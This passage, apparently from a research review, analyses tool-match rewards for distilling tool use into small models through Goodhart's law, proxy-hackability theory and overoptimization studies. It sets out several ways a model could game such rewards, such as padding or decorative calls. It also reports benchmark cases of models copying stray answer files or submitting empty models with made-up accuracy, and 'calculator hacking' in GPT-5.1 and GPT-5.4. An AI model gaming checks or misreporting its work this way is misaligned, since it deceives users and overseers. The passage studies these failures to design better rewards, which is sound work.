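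Raising the match weight from the standard 0.3 to 0.5 brought the student's choice of tools slightly closer to the teacher's. The alignment score rose by 0.32 points, to the highest in the table, but all three task scores fell, by 0.64 on mathematics, 0.50 on function calling and 0.54 on retrieval. Choi and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between alignment and usefulness and treat 0.3 as the balance point.

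The validity term matters more than its small weight suggests. Without it, function calling and retrieval scores fell to their lowest values in the table. On function calling, the student trained without it scored 30.18, below the 30.88 of the student trained on correctness alone in the ablation. This may help explain how practice with a calculator improves a student's use of a search engine. Set matching rewards the choice among calculator functions, none of which exist in the retrieval test. The student more likely carries over a general habit of making calls that run and not repeating them needlessly. The researchers found that students trained on correctness alone or with exact match sometimes called unfamiliar tools many times over, while those trained with the full reward made fewer calls and varied less.

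With equal weights, a student that gets the answer wrong with the teacher's tools earns 0.67, the same as one that gets the answer right without any tools. Yet the mathematics score fell by only 0.9 points. Either the weights matter less than these rewards suggest, or such ties seldom affected what the student learned.

The choice of matching rule mattered about as much as the weights. Set matching scored 27.95 on mathematics and F1 came second with 27.43, while ordered match, multiset match and recall scored between 26.98 and 27.21. Set matching also came first and F1 second on the other tests. Since the five rules also behaved alike during training, Choi and colleagues conclude that their contribution is a family of flexible rewards, and that other members of it may suit other tasks better. All five rules ignore the arguments of the tool calls, but they are not equally flexible, since ordered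 match still requires the teacher's order and number of calls.

### How much the small differences can bear

Most of the differences in these last two experiments are below one point, and Choi and colleagues trained each setting only once. They tested each trained model three times, which averages out chance variation in testing but not in training. Two runs with the same reward can produce different students because the attempts they learn from are sampled at random.

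The paper contains some accidental repeats that show roughly how large this effect is. Qwen2.5-7B trained with correctness and exact match scored 19.10 on retrieval in the main comparison and 15.42 in the ablation. It was slightly ahead of the correctness-only student on function calling and retrieval in the main comparison, but in the ablation it trailed by 1.1 and 2.6 points respectively. The full reward gave steadier results on mathematics, with 28.63, 27.88 and 27.95 in three experiments, but its function-calling score was about two points higher in the main comparison than in the other two experiments.

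Given swings of that size, the 0.32 increase in the alignment score could easily be chance. The fall in all three task scores is a little more convincing because they moved together, but they all come from the same trained model, so one unlucky run would lower them all. The drop without a correctness reward is much larger, at more than three points on mathematics and ten on the alignment score, and is harder to attribute to chance.

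The main comparison reports averages over ten runs. These are probably ten tests of one trained model, since the untrained models also have ten runs each. If so, the paper's significance tests do not account for how much results would vary if the model were trained again.

The best evidence for the full reward is that it consistently beat the correctness-only reward. It did so for all six students on all three kinds of test, including two students from Meta's LLaMA family that Choi and colleagues first fine-tuned briefly. It did so again when they replaced GRPO with two related algorithms, DAPO and GDPO. The gains on mathematics ranged from 1.7 to 3.2 points. The two extra terms therefore probably help, but none of these repeats separates the effect of set matching from that of the validity reward.

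The size of the benefit on function calling is harder to judge because scores depend heavily on the test setup. Choi and colleagues measured 24.00 on BFCL version 4 for an untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and set matching raised this to 25.70. Gao and colleagues measured 11.14 for an untrained model of the same name on the same version of the benchmark. Their best training method raised it to 24.13, about the score Choi and colleagues measured before training. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the untrained model got 4.5% of one category of tasks right, and GRPO alone raised that to 81%. This suggests the model had mostly been failing to write calls in the expected form, so some of the apparent improvement in tool use on this benchmark may be better formatting.

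### What the researchers claim and concede

Choi and colleagues claim that flexible matching works better for small students than strictly copying the teacher when a program can check tool use. They do not extend this claim to web browsers or desktop software, where a student would also have to cope with noisy observations and keep track of a long task. They trained only on mathematics and acknowledge that a teacher's correct solutions may still use tools poorly.

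Under their formula, a wrong answer reached with the teacher's tools still earns up to 0.4. They therefore go too far when they write that the correctness and validity rewards prevent the student from earning rewards for invalid or unsuccessful solutions. To rule out that 0.4, they would have needed a correctness gate, which rewards matching tools only when the answer is right.

The experiments also did not test whether the students used what the tools returned. They counted calls, checked which ones ran, compared the mix of tools with the teacher's and scored the answers. A student that solved the problem in its reasoning and then made the expected calls just for the bonus would have done well on all these measures.

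## Goodhart's law and the tool-match score

A tool-match reward helps only if a student that calls the teacher's tools is more likely to have reasoned well. This can be true before training and false afterwards, because training changes which attempts match.

### A match before and after training

Suppose that 60% of an untrained student's attempts are sound. Its sound attempts use the teacher's set of tools 90% of the time, and its unsound attempts do so 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a matching attempt is sound is

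$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.54}{0.62} = 0.87$$

Suppose training teaches the student to match on 95% of its unsound attempts and changes nothing else. The 0.2 in the formula becomes 0.95, and the probability falls to 0.54/0.92, or 0.59. That is slightly below the 0.60 that an observer would guess without looking at the tools.

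| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that match | 62% | 92% |
| Attempts that are sound | 60% | 60% |
| Probability that a matching attempt is sound | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Probability that a non-matching attempt is sound | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Correlation between matching and soundness | 0.71 | −0.09 |

A designer who watched only the reward would see matches rise by half, although the reasoning had not improved. Failing to match is now even a better sign of sound reasoning than matching. A match is informative only while sound and unsound attempts match at different rates, so in this example it stops being informative once unsound attempts also match 90% of the time.

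These numbers are made up, but the mechanism is realistic. An unsound attempt that matches the teacher's tools earns the same bonus as a sound one that does, and training reinforces both. Learning which tools go with which kind of problem may be easier for a student than learning to reason. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) bases its reward-hacking detector on the similar idea that models hack when exploiting a loophole takes less effort than doing the task.

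A measure can lose its value even while the goal improves. If soundness had risen to 80% during the same training, the student would be better, but a match would still be useless as evidence of soundness (0.79 against a base rate of 0.80). El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing the measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. An unsound attempt that matches produces one wrong answer if the tool is a calculator, but if the tool deletes files, a few such attempts could do more harm than all the good ones do good.

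### Four variants of the law

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They describe four variants, which often occur together: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but height is an imperfect guide, so the team will be worse than you would expect from its height. In the tool-match example, 8 of every 62 matching attempts are unsound even before training, and a reward for matching reinforces those too.

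In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the system into a range where the relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they were built for. Set matching ignores how often a student calls each tool, which does little harm while students make three or four calls per problem. If training produced attempts with fifty calls to `multiply`, the missing count would matter a great deal, and the designer would have seen no sign of the problem in the untrained student's behavior.

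Causal Goodhart is the most important variant for tool matching. A good student calls `multiply` and then `subtract` because it has worked out that it needs a total and then a difference. The influence runs in one direction:

$$\text{understanding of the problem} \;\rightarrow\; \text{plan} \;\rightarrow\; \text{tools called}$$

An observer can follow these arrows backwards and infer from the tools that the student probably had a good plan. But changing the tools does not change the plan, just as raising a pupil's recorded grade does not teach the pupil anything. If a program forced the student to call exactly the teacher's tools on every problem, every attempt would match, but the share of sound attempts would stay at 60%, and a match would carry no information about whether an attempt was sound.

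Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation, and describe two other interventions that break the link in different places. The first acts on an intermediate step. For example, a student could learn a stock plan for problems about money and so choose the right tools without understanding the problem. The second acts on a shared cause, such as problem difficulty. Easy problems make both sound reasoning and matching more likely, so part of the original correlation comes from the mix of easy and hard problems. A designer who kept only the easy ones would get more of both but weaken the link between them.

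Reinforcement learning is less crude than forcing the student to use the teacher's tools, because it reinforces the whole attempt, including the reasoning before each call. At the start, 87% of the matching attempts are sound, so early updates may improve the reasoning. But the reward is the same whether the student chose the tools by planning or out of habit, so the student can learn either.

Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent whose goals differ from those of whoever set the measure. In a story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A student model could similarly solve a problem in its reasoning and then make the expected tool calls only to earn the bonus.

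### Why safe proxies are rare

It would be convenient to have a proxy that could never lead a student astray. Skalse and colleagues define such a proxy in terms of policies, where a policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. A trained model is one example. Let J(π) be the average reward that policy π earns. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

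$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

In words, moving from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Set matching fails this test. A student that makes all the teacher's calls and then misreads the results earns the bonus, but a student that reasons soundly misses it if it subtracts without calling a tool.

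Designing a better proxy is harder than it looks. In Skalse and colleagues' example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. The proxy gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen. If the robot either always or never cleans each room, this proxy is unhackable, because switching to a set of rooms with a higher proxy reward never makes the result worth less to the owner.

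If the robot can also act at random, the proxy becomes hackable, even though neither reward has changed. A robot that always cleans the attic, and cleans the bedroom half the time, earns 1.5 from the proxy and is worth 1.5 to the owner. A robot that always cleans the attic and the kitchen earns only 1 from the proxy but is worth 2 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. When the set of policies includes all those that choose actions at random, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy as the true reward does or give them all the same reward. The same is true when the set is limited to policies that earn nearly the highest proxy reward, or to policies that are almost deterministic. For a finite set of policies, some useful unhackable proxy always exists, but a designer might not think of it.

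The theorems assume a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. A language model cannot represent every possible policy, so the impossibility result does not apply to it exactly. The definition is also strict, since one bad pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if training would never find them. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked.

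Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a weaker requirement and define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as the model before training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates their test, under which hacking occurs if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. The tool-match reward in the example qualifies as a proxy because its correlation with the true reward was 0.71 before training. If the student that matched most often were still sound 60% of the time, it would not count as hacking, but at 55% it would.

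### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) reported the best-known measurements of this decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which are neural networks that predict which of two responses people would prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these labels to train proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

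They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. If d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and the optimized model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

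Here α reflects the early gain and β how quickly it wears off. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks where log d = α/β − 1. The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores.

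Noise alone would not explain the downturn. If a proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, each extra point of proxy score brings an expected gain of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of gold. With equal variances, half of every improvement is real, and the gold score never falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. They did not expect their models to be capable of the adversarial kind, and warned that their formulas might fail for models that were.

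Later work shows that the true reward does not always rise and then fall. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under best-of-n and some similar methods, it has at most one turning point. It may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains why an imperfect proxy need not cause a decline. A proxy that scores every response exactly one point too high still ranks them correctly. Errors do damage when they favor behavior that optimization can make more common, such as unsound attempts that earn a bonus for matching.

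The 2022 study did not find a clean rule for how the amount of training data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the allowed divergence from the original model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

Optimizing further than log M supports brings no more gain and risks a decline. The researchers tested the part of the rule that concerns data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. That part explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward across ten combinations of proxy size, labelling noise and method, though a plain log M fitted almost as well. Under this rule, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only about 40%. In these tests,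 the researchers selected among responses and did not train the language model. The rule gives little reason to trust set matching, because set matching is a fixed comparison whose errors do not shrink as the designer collects more data.

The closest parallel to tool matching is training on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model checks. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical rubrics. Every 20 steps, they graded its answers to separate test questions with both the judge used in training and a stronger one. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

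Yang and colleagues attribute the fall to the fixed criteria, which let the model find one shortcut that satisfies a criterion and reuse it at every step. When they dropped a random half of the criteria at each step, the fall on science questions shrank from 21.5 points to 16.4. Set matching is just as fixed, because the teacher's set of tools for a problem never changes. A table of final scores, like those from the set-matching experiments, cannot show whether a student had scored higher earlier in training.

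A better judge would not solve the whole problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that did well on a correctly applied rubric, but strong judges preferred its untrained version when they compared overall quality without the rubric. The rubric rewarded complete coverage more directly than it penalized wordiness and factual errors. Set matching is an extreme case because a program can compare two sets of tools perfectly, but the resulting score doesn't measure the reasoning.

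Sometimes the true reward never rises. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model trained to produce surface features such as citations and legal phrasing. Over about 15,000 scored responses, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. Training made the answers look more like legal writing without making them more correct.

### Rewarding the measurable part of a job

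Economists studied a similar problem in setting wages. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employee whose job has several parts, some easier to measure than others. In a simple version, the employee divides effort between a measurable task and an unmeasurable one, and finds an hour on either equally tiring. The employee doesn't mind a moderate amount of work, so an employer paying a fixed wage can ask for a sensible split.

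If the employer then adds a bonus for the measurable task, an hour on either task is equally tiring but only the measurable one earns extra money, so the employee moves all effort to it. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best bonus is zero. This can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have a good, objective measure of output and employees respond strongly to incentives.

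For a student model, calling the right tools is the measurable task and reasoning well is the unmeasured one. The comparison with a human worker is loose, because a model does not get tired, though a small model has limited capacity and receives a limited number of training updates. The correctness reward also indirectly rewards good reasoning. Learning one task may help with the other, since a student that learns when to multiply has learned something about the problem.

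The experiments with set matching only weakly support the comparison. Task scores fell when Choi and colleagues put more weight on matching, as we would expect from the economic model, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance. The student with no correctness reward fits the comparison less well, since its mix of tools was the least like the teacher's.

### From the boat race to tool-using models

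Skalse and colleagues recount a classic case of specification gaming from 2016, in which a program that learned to play a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course. A player trying to win the race normally collects bonus items while moving along the course. The program collected them without making that progress, which makes this a clear example of causal Goodhart.

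Models that use tools have many more ways to do this, because they can often read and change the files that determine their score. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from four companies in a closed environment with a command line, a Python interpreter and access to files. The tasks fell into four families, each with six steps: building data pipelines, searching logs, speeding up code and reconstructing damaged records. Models could solve the tasks honestly or take shortcuts, such as reading stray files that contained answers or fabricating intermediate results. The instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring. Hidden tests scored the answers, and separate rules flagged exploits in the logs, so a run could count as both correct and exploitative.

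In one log-searching task, doing the work honestly took about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 listed the directory, found a file of precomputed answers that the instructions had not mentioned, and copied them in two calls. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a classifier. It read the checking script, saw that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with made-up accuracy figures.

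Here are the exploit rates for seven of the models. The hard versions required more honest work but offered the same shortcuts.

| | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models exploited more on the hard tasks, where successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. This fits the idea that shortcuts become more attractive as honest work gets harder. The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and initial training, but developers refined V3 mainly by fine-tuning on examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. The gap between the two models may reflect that difference, though other parts of their later training also differed.

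The small rates are less reliable than the large gaps. Thaman ran each model on ten instances of each task family, or 60 steps per family, so a single exploit would be 1.7% of a family's steps. DeepSeek-V3's published rates for individual families are between 0.4% and 0.8%, so they cannot be simple shares of those steps. The models are also from 2025 or earlier.

Thaman's test measured how finished models behave and did not train any of them to match a teacher's tools. But it suggests that a list of tool names would do little to distinguish honest runs from dishonest ones in such an environment, because both can consist of shell commands and file operations. Closing off the shortcuts with stricter checks and restricted file access cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

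### How far a proxy can help

An imperfect proxy can still be useful if the designer doesn't optimize it too hard. In the example from the start of this section, suppose that nobody trains the student, and a program picks a matching attempt whenever there is one. With two attempts per problem, the chosen one is sound 77% of the time, up from 60%. With four, it is sound 86% of the time, and the figure rises toward 87% as more attempts are added. Selection is safe here because the student stays the same, so its unsound attempts still match only 20% of the time. Training is riskier because it can raise that 20%.

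Training against a flawed proxy often does no harm. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimized many randomly generated proxies in small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. Because these proxies were random blends of reward functions, that figure doesn't estimate the risk for a particular rule such as set matching.

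They explain this geometrically, representing each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction in that space. Moving through the interior in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward if the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and each such turn may send it in a direction that lowers the true reward.

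This gives a rule for when to stop training. If the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, training should end once the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this prevents a decline in the true reward, and it did in all their experiments. But the rule is cautious, and on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It can also fail if the designer underestimates the angle.

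A more common way to limit optimization is to penalize divergence from the original model. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, this penalty acted like stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model, though they caution that this may depend on their settings. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed, flawed objective tends towards catastrophe, but that limiting its capabilities by the right amount leads to valuable outcomes. They also note that most known examples of reward hacking are harmless.

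For a tool-match reward, the limit depends on how quickly the student learns to match without sound reasoning. The reward rises whether or not the reasoning is sound, so a designer would need to grade the reasoning in a sample of matching attempts throughout training, and stop or change the reward when the share with sound reasoning begins to fall. Such grading is expensive, but it can be done occasionally. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the one they trained with, so they used it only for periodic checks.

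## How a model can match the tools without sound reasoning

A tool-match reward depends on which tools a student calls, so a student can earn it with decorative calls, whose results have no effect on its later reasoning or answer. *Proof-of-Use*, a paper on models that do web research, uses the term "tool-call hacking" for earning rewards this way.

### Five ways to earn the match

In the earlier notebook problem, buying 48 notebooks at 37 pence each leaves 224 pence from a £20 note, and the teacher's tool set is {multiply, subtract}. Choi and colleagues' formula gives 0.7 for a right answer, 0.3 for matching the tool set, and 0.1 if every tool call runs.

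The simplest way to match the teacher's tools is to add a pointless call, as one student did in the square-root example. Here, a student that calls only `multiply(48, 37)` and does the subtraction in its reasoning can add `subtract(1, 1)` and raise its reward from 0.8 to 1.1.

A student can also work out the answer first and make the calls afterwards. It gets 1,776 and then 224 in its reasoning, calls `multiply(48, 37)` and `subtract(2000, 1776)`, gets the same numbers back and answers 224. This too earns 1.1 instead of 0.8. The calls may be sensible checks. They are useless as checks only if the student would have answered 224 whatever the calculator returned, and we can't tell that from the trajectory, because the calculator returned the numbers the student already had. The teacher's own calls in the t(g(16)) problem also came after it had found the answer.

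Sometimes the student makes a relevant call but ignores the result. Suppose it miscalculates 48 × 37 as 1,676 on its own, then calls `multiply(48, 37)`, gets 1,776, and carries on with 1,676 anyway. It calls `subtract(2000, 1676)`, gets 324, and answers 324. This attempt earns 0.4, while the same wrong answer without any calls would earn 0.1. The correctness term favors using the result in this case, since continuing with 1,776 would have earned 1.1. On problems where the student's own figure is right, it earns the same whether it uses or ignores the result.

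The fourth way is to learn which tools usually go with which type of problem. A student that habitually multiplies and then subtracts whenever a problem mentions money might call `multiply(48, 20)`, get 960, call `subtract(2000, 960)` and answer 1040. It has confused the banknote with the price, but it used the right tools and earns 0.4. If the teacher used {multiply, subtract} on 80% of the money problems, the student would earn an average of 0.24 out of a possible 0.3 for matching tools, without understanding the problems. Guessing is even easier when there are few tools. If search is the only tool and the teacher always searches, any search earns the match.

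The last way works only if the designer replaces set matching with recall. The student then calls every function of the calculator once, with arguments such as `add(1, 1)`, and works out 224 in its reasoning. The only drawback is that a call may fail, which can lower the reward by at most 0.1. A student that has called one of the teacher's two tools gains 0.15 by raising its recall from a half to one, so calling every function increases its total reward even if some calls are certain to fail.

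### When an extra call pays

Under set matching, an extra tool can help or hurt. Take a student whose tools do not yet match the teacher's. Let p be the chance that one more call completes the set and e the chance that the call fails. The call gains 0.3 with probability p and loses 0.1 with probability e, so it pays on average if

$$0.3\,p > 0.1\,e \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p > \frac{e}{3}$$

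In the untrained 8-billion-parameter model that Choi and colleagues studied, 31.6% of calls were invalid. At that error rate, the extra call raises the expected reward if it has about an 11% or greater chance of completing the set. At the teacher's error rate of 1.7%, a 0.6% chance is enough. Training with the validity reward brings invalid calls close to zero, so padding puts less reward at risk as training goes on. It also risks nothing in an attempt where an earlier call has failed, because the 0.1 validity reward is already lost.

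This calculation assumes that a failed call still counts towards the set. If it doesn't, the threshold at the higher error rate rises from 11% to 15%. The student may also have matched the teacher's set already, which it can't check, and an extra tool would then break the match. Allowing for this, the call raises the expected reward only if its chance of completing the set exceeds, by more than e/3, the chance that the set was already complete.

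The most serious objection is that extra calls can damage the answer, which is worth more than twice as much as the match. The small model's accuracy was 29.8 points lower in attempts with an invalid call. If the invalid calls caused that whole drop, the average cost of an extra call would be

$$0.1 \times 0.316 + 0.7 \times 0.316 \times 0.298 \approx 0.098$$

and the call would need a 33% chance of completing the set. That is probably too high, since harder problems may explain part of the drop. A student that has already settled its answer also has less to lose from a failed call, though the one that answered 5 to the t(g(16)) problem lost a correct answer by making extra checks.

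GRPO can give a small bonus a large effect. Suppose four attempts at the notebook problem all reach 224, but only one matches the teacher's tools, because it includes a pointless subtraction. The rewards are 1.1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, and the advantages are +1.73 for the padded attempt and −0.58 for each of the others. A group with one right answer and three wrong ones would have the same advantages. When every attempt at a problem gets the same result, the 0.7 for correctness cancels out, and the student learns only from the match and validity terms.

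All of this is inferred from the formula. Choi and colleagues neither report this kind of gaming nor test for it, and their students may never have learned it. On unfamiliar tools, students trained with the full reward made fewer calls than those trained on correctness alone, which we wouldn't expect if they had learned to pad their attempts. But a student could add a single unneeded call to some of its attempts without raising the total by much.

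### Calculator hacking

The evidence of gaming is better for related rewards than for tool matching itself. One example appeared in ChatGPT in November 2025 with the release of GPT-5.1. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched. If a user asked for a city's population density, for example, the model could recall the population and area from its training, have the browser tool divide one by the other, and reply as though it had looked the figure up.

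OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classifies this as reward hacking. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behavior across the releases it covers. The OpenAI system card for GPT-5.4 lists calculator hacking among deceptive behaviors, under the name "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

The company's researchers say little in these documents about how the model acquired the behavior. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, write that GPT-5.1 "learned to invoke search superficially as if it were a calculator". Training may have rewarded the model for calling the web tool without checking what it used the tool for, which would explain this behavior, but they do not describe the reward. If that was the cause, the model was exploiting the same weakness that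 set matching has. A program that compares tool names gives the same result whether the model used the browser to look something up or to do a sum.

The behavior continued after GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues measured it by running an automated grader on the model's replies and reasoning in a large sample of de-identified ChatGPT conversations. They also tried to forecast the rate for GPT-5.4 by taking users' conversations with GPT-5.2, deleting the last reply and having GPT-5.4 write a new one.

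| | Calculator hacking per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, observed | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4, forecast | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4, observed | 35.2 |

The observed rate for GPT-5.4 was about one turn in 2,800. That was 21 times the forecast, the largest error among the 20 kinds of misbehavior that Williams and colleagues tracked. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have given a closer estimate.

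They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the live product, and less to changes in what users asked. They suspect the main problem was the software they used to generate the replies, which differed from ChatGPT's and which they have since changed. The rate of this kind of gaming can therefore depend heavily on the setup in which the tools run. The method was better at detecting that the behavior existed. Applied to GPT-5.1 in retrospect, the automated audit would have found calculator hacking before release, without anyone having thought to look for it.

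### Tools chosen by a cue in the question

A student that picks its tools by the type of problem may recognize the type from a superficial feature of the text. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created such a feature to see whether a model would learn to rely on it.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on 1,000 questions and given two tools, a web search and a Python interpreter. Half were factual questions whose answers the model could look up, and half were mathematics problems from the DeepMath collection, where code could help. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever tools the model used.

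In each training run, the researchers added one cue to all the factual questions and left the mathematics problems unchanged. The three cues were a line resembling a web index label, `Source: [WEB_INDEX_742]`; the tag `[REFERENCE]`; and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags, a format common in systems that retrieve documents. None of these cues affects whether a question needs a search.

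The researchers then gave the trained model mathematics problems, once with the cue and once without. Since the problem was otherwise identical, any difference in how often the model searched must come from the cue or from chance. These are the search rates in percent, on new DeepMath problems and on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that the model had not trained on:

| Cue | DeepMath, no cue | DeepMath, cue | GSM8K, no cue | GSM8K, cue |
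|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index line | 2.7 | 22.6 | 0.9 | 40.1 |
| Reference tag | 1.8 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 21.3 |
| Answer-tag instruction | 1.7 | 23.4 | 0.0 | 9.5 |

The cues raise the trained model's search rate by up to 39.2 points. They made almost no difference before training, and they raised the search rate by at most 1.8 points in a model trained on the same questions without cues. The model therefore learned to associate the cues with searching during training.

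A reward for right answers was unlikely to prevent this. In training, the cue appeared only on questions where searching helped, so the model was never penalized for searching in response to it. A needless search also doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. With the web-index line, the model searched on two fifths of the GSM8K problems and got 83.0% right, compared with 84.4% without the line. Accuracy fell more with the answer-tag instruction, from 93.4% to 81.6%, but extra searches can't explain the whole drop because the search rate rose by only 9.5 points.

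#### When the association forms

In the reverse experiment, the researchers added programming cues, such as a code notebook header, to the mathematics training problems, then tested whether these cues made the model run Python on factual questions. The cues had no clear effect. On the factual questions most like those in training, the largest rise was 5.2 points, but the same cue produced a rise of 4.1 points in a model trained without it.

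Yang and colleagues conclude that the difference arises because a model ties a cue to a tool only once it has learned to use the tool well. During training, the model's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. If they are right, a model becomes more prone to such shortcuts as it improves.

Another possible explanation was that the programming cues were weaker. To separate the two explanations, the researchers swapped the cues. When they put the programming cues on the factual questions, which the model did learn to answer, needless searches on mathematics rose by at most 3.5 points. When they put the search cues on the mathematics problems, which it didn't learn, needless Python calls on factual questions rose by at most 2.2 points. A strong association seems to need both a tool the model has learned to use and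 a cue whose meaning suits that tool.

The part about meaning rests on several cues and is fairly convincing. The part about competence is weaker because it comes from comparing one tool the model learned to use with one it didn't, and the two differ in other ways. For example, a 7-billion-parameter model can solve many mathematics problems without code, but it cannot work out an obscure fact. Testing the same tool at several stages of training would isolate competence better. The researchers also trained each condition only once, for 30 updates.

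The researchers used the answer-tag instruction as the cue and varied how reliably it predicted the need for a search. When the instruction appeared only on factual questions during training, it raised searches on DeepMath by 21.7 points. When 10% or 20% of the questions carrying it were mathematics problems, the rise was about 12 points. At 30% the rise disappeared, and it stayed near 2 points or below at higher shares. The threshold may well differ for other cues, but the result suggests that an easy precaution is to include enough training problems where the usual cue is present and the usual tool is useless.

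#### What this says about match rewards

This experiment had no teacher, and the reward depended only on the answer. It shows that reinforcement learning can still tie the choice of tool to a superficial feature of the question, but it does not show that a tool-match reward causes this or makes it worse.

In principle, a match reward could strengthen or weaken the association between the cue and searching. On a factual question with the cue, the teacher would probably search too, so the bonus would go to attempts that search and could strengthen the association. On a mathematics problem with the cue, a needless search would break the match under set matching, and the student would lose 0.3. A reward for correctness alone would not penalize that search. But the penalty can correct the habit only if training includes mathematics problems with the cue. Yang and colleagues' main experiment included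 none, so set matching would not have corrected the habit there.

#### A penalty for unnecessary calls

Yang and colleagues removed the effect by having a second model, GPT-5 Nano, judge every tool call. The judge saw the question, the name of the tool and the input, and decided whether a competent model could answer correctly without that tool. If it could, the call was unnecessary and cost 0.5:

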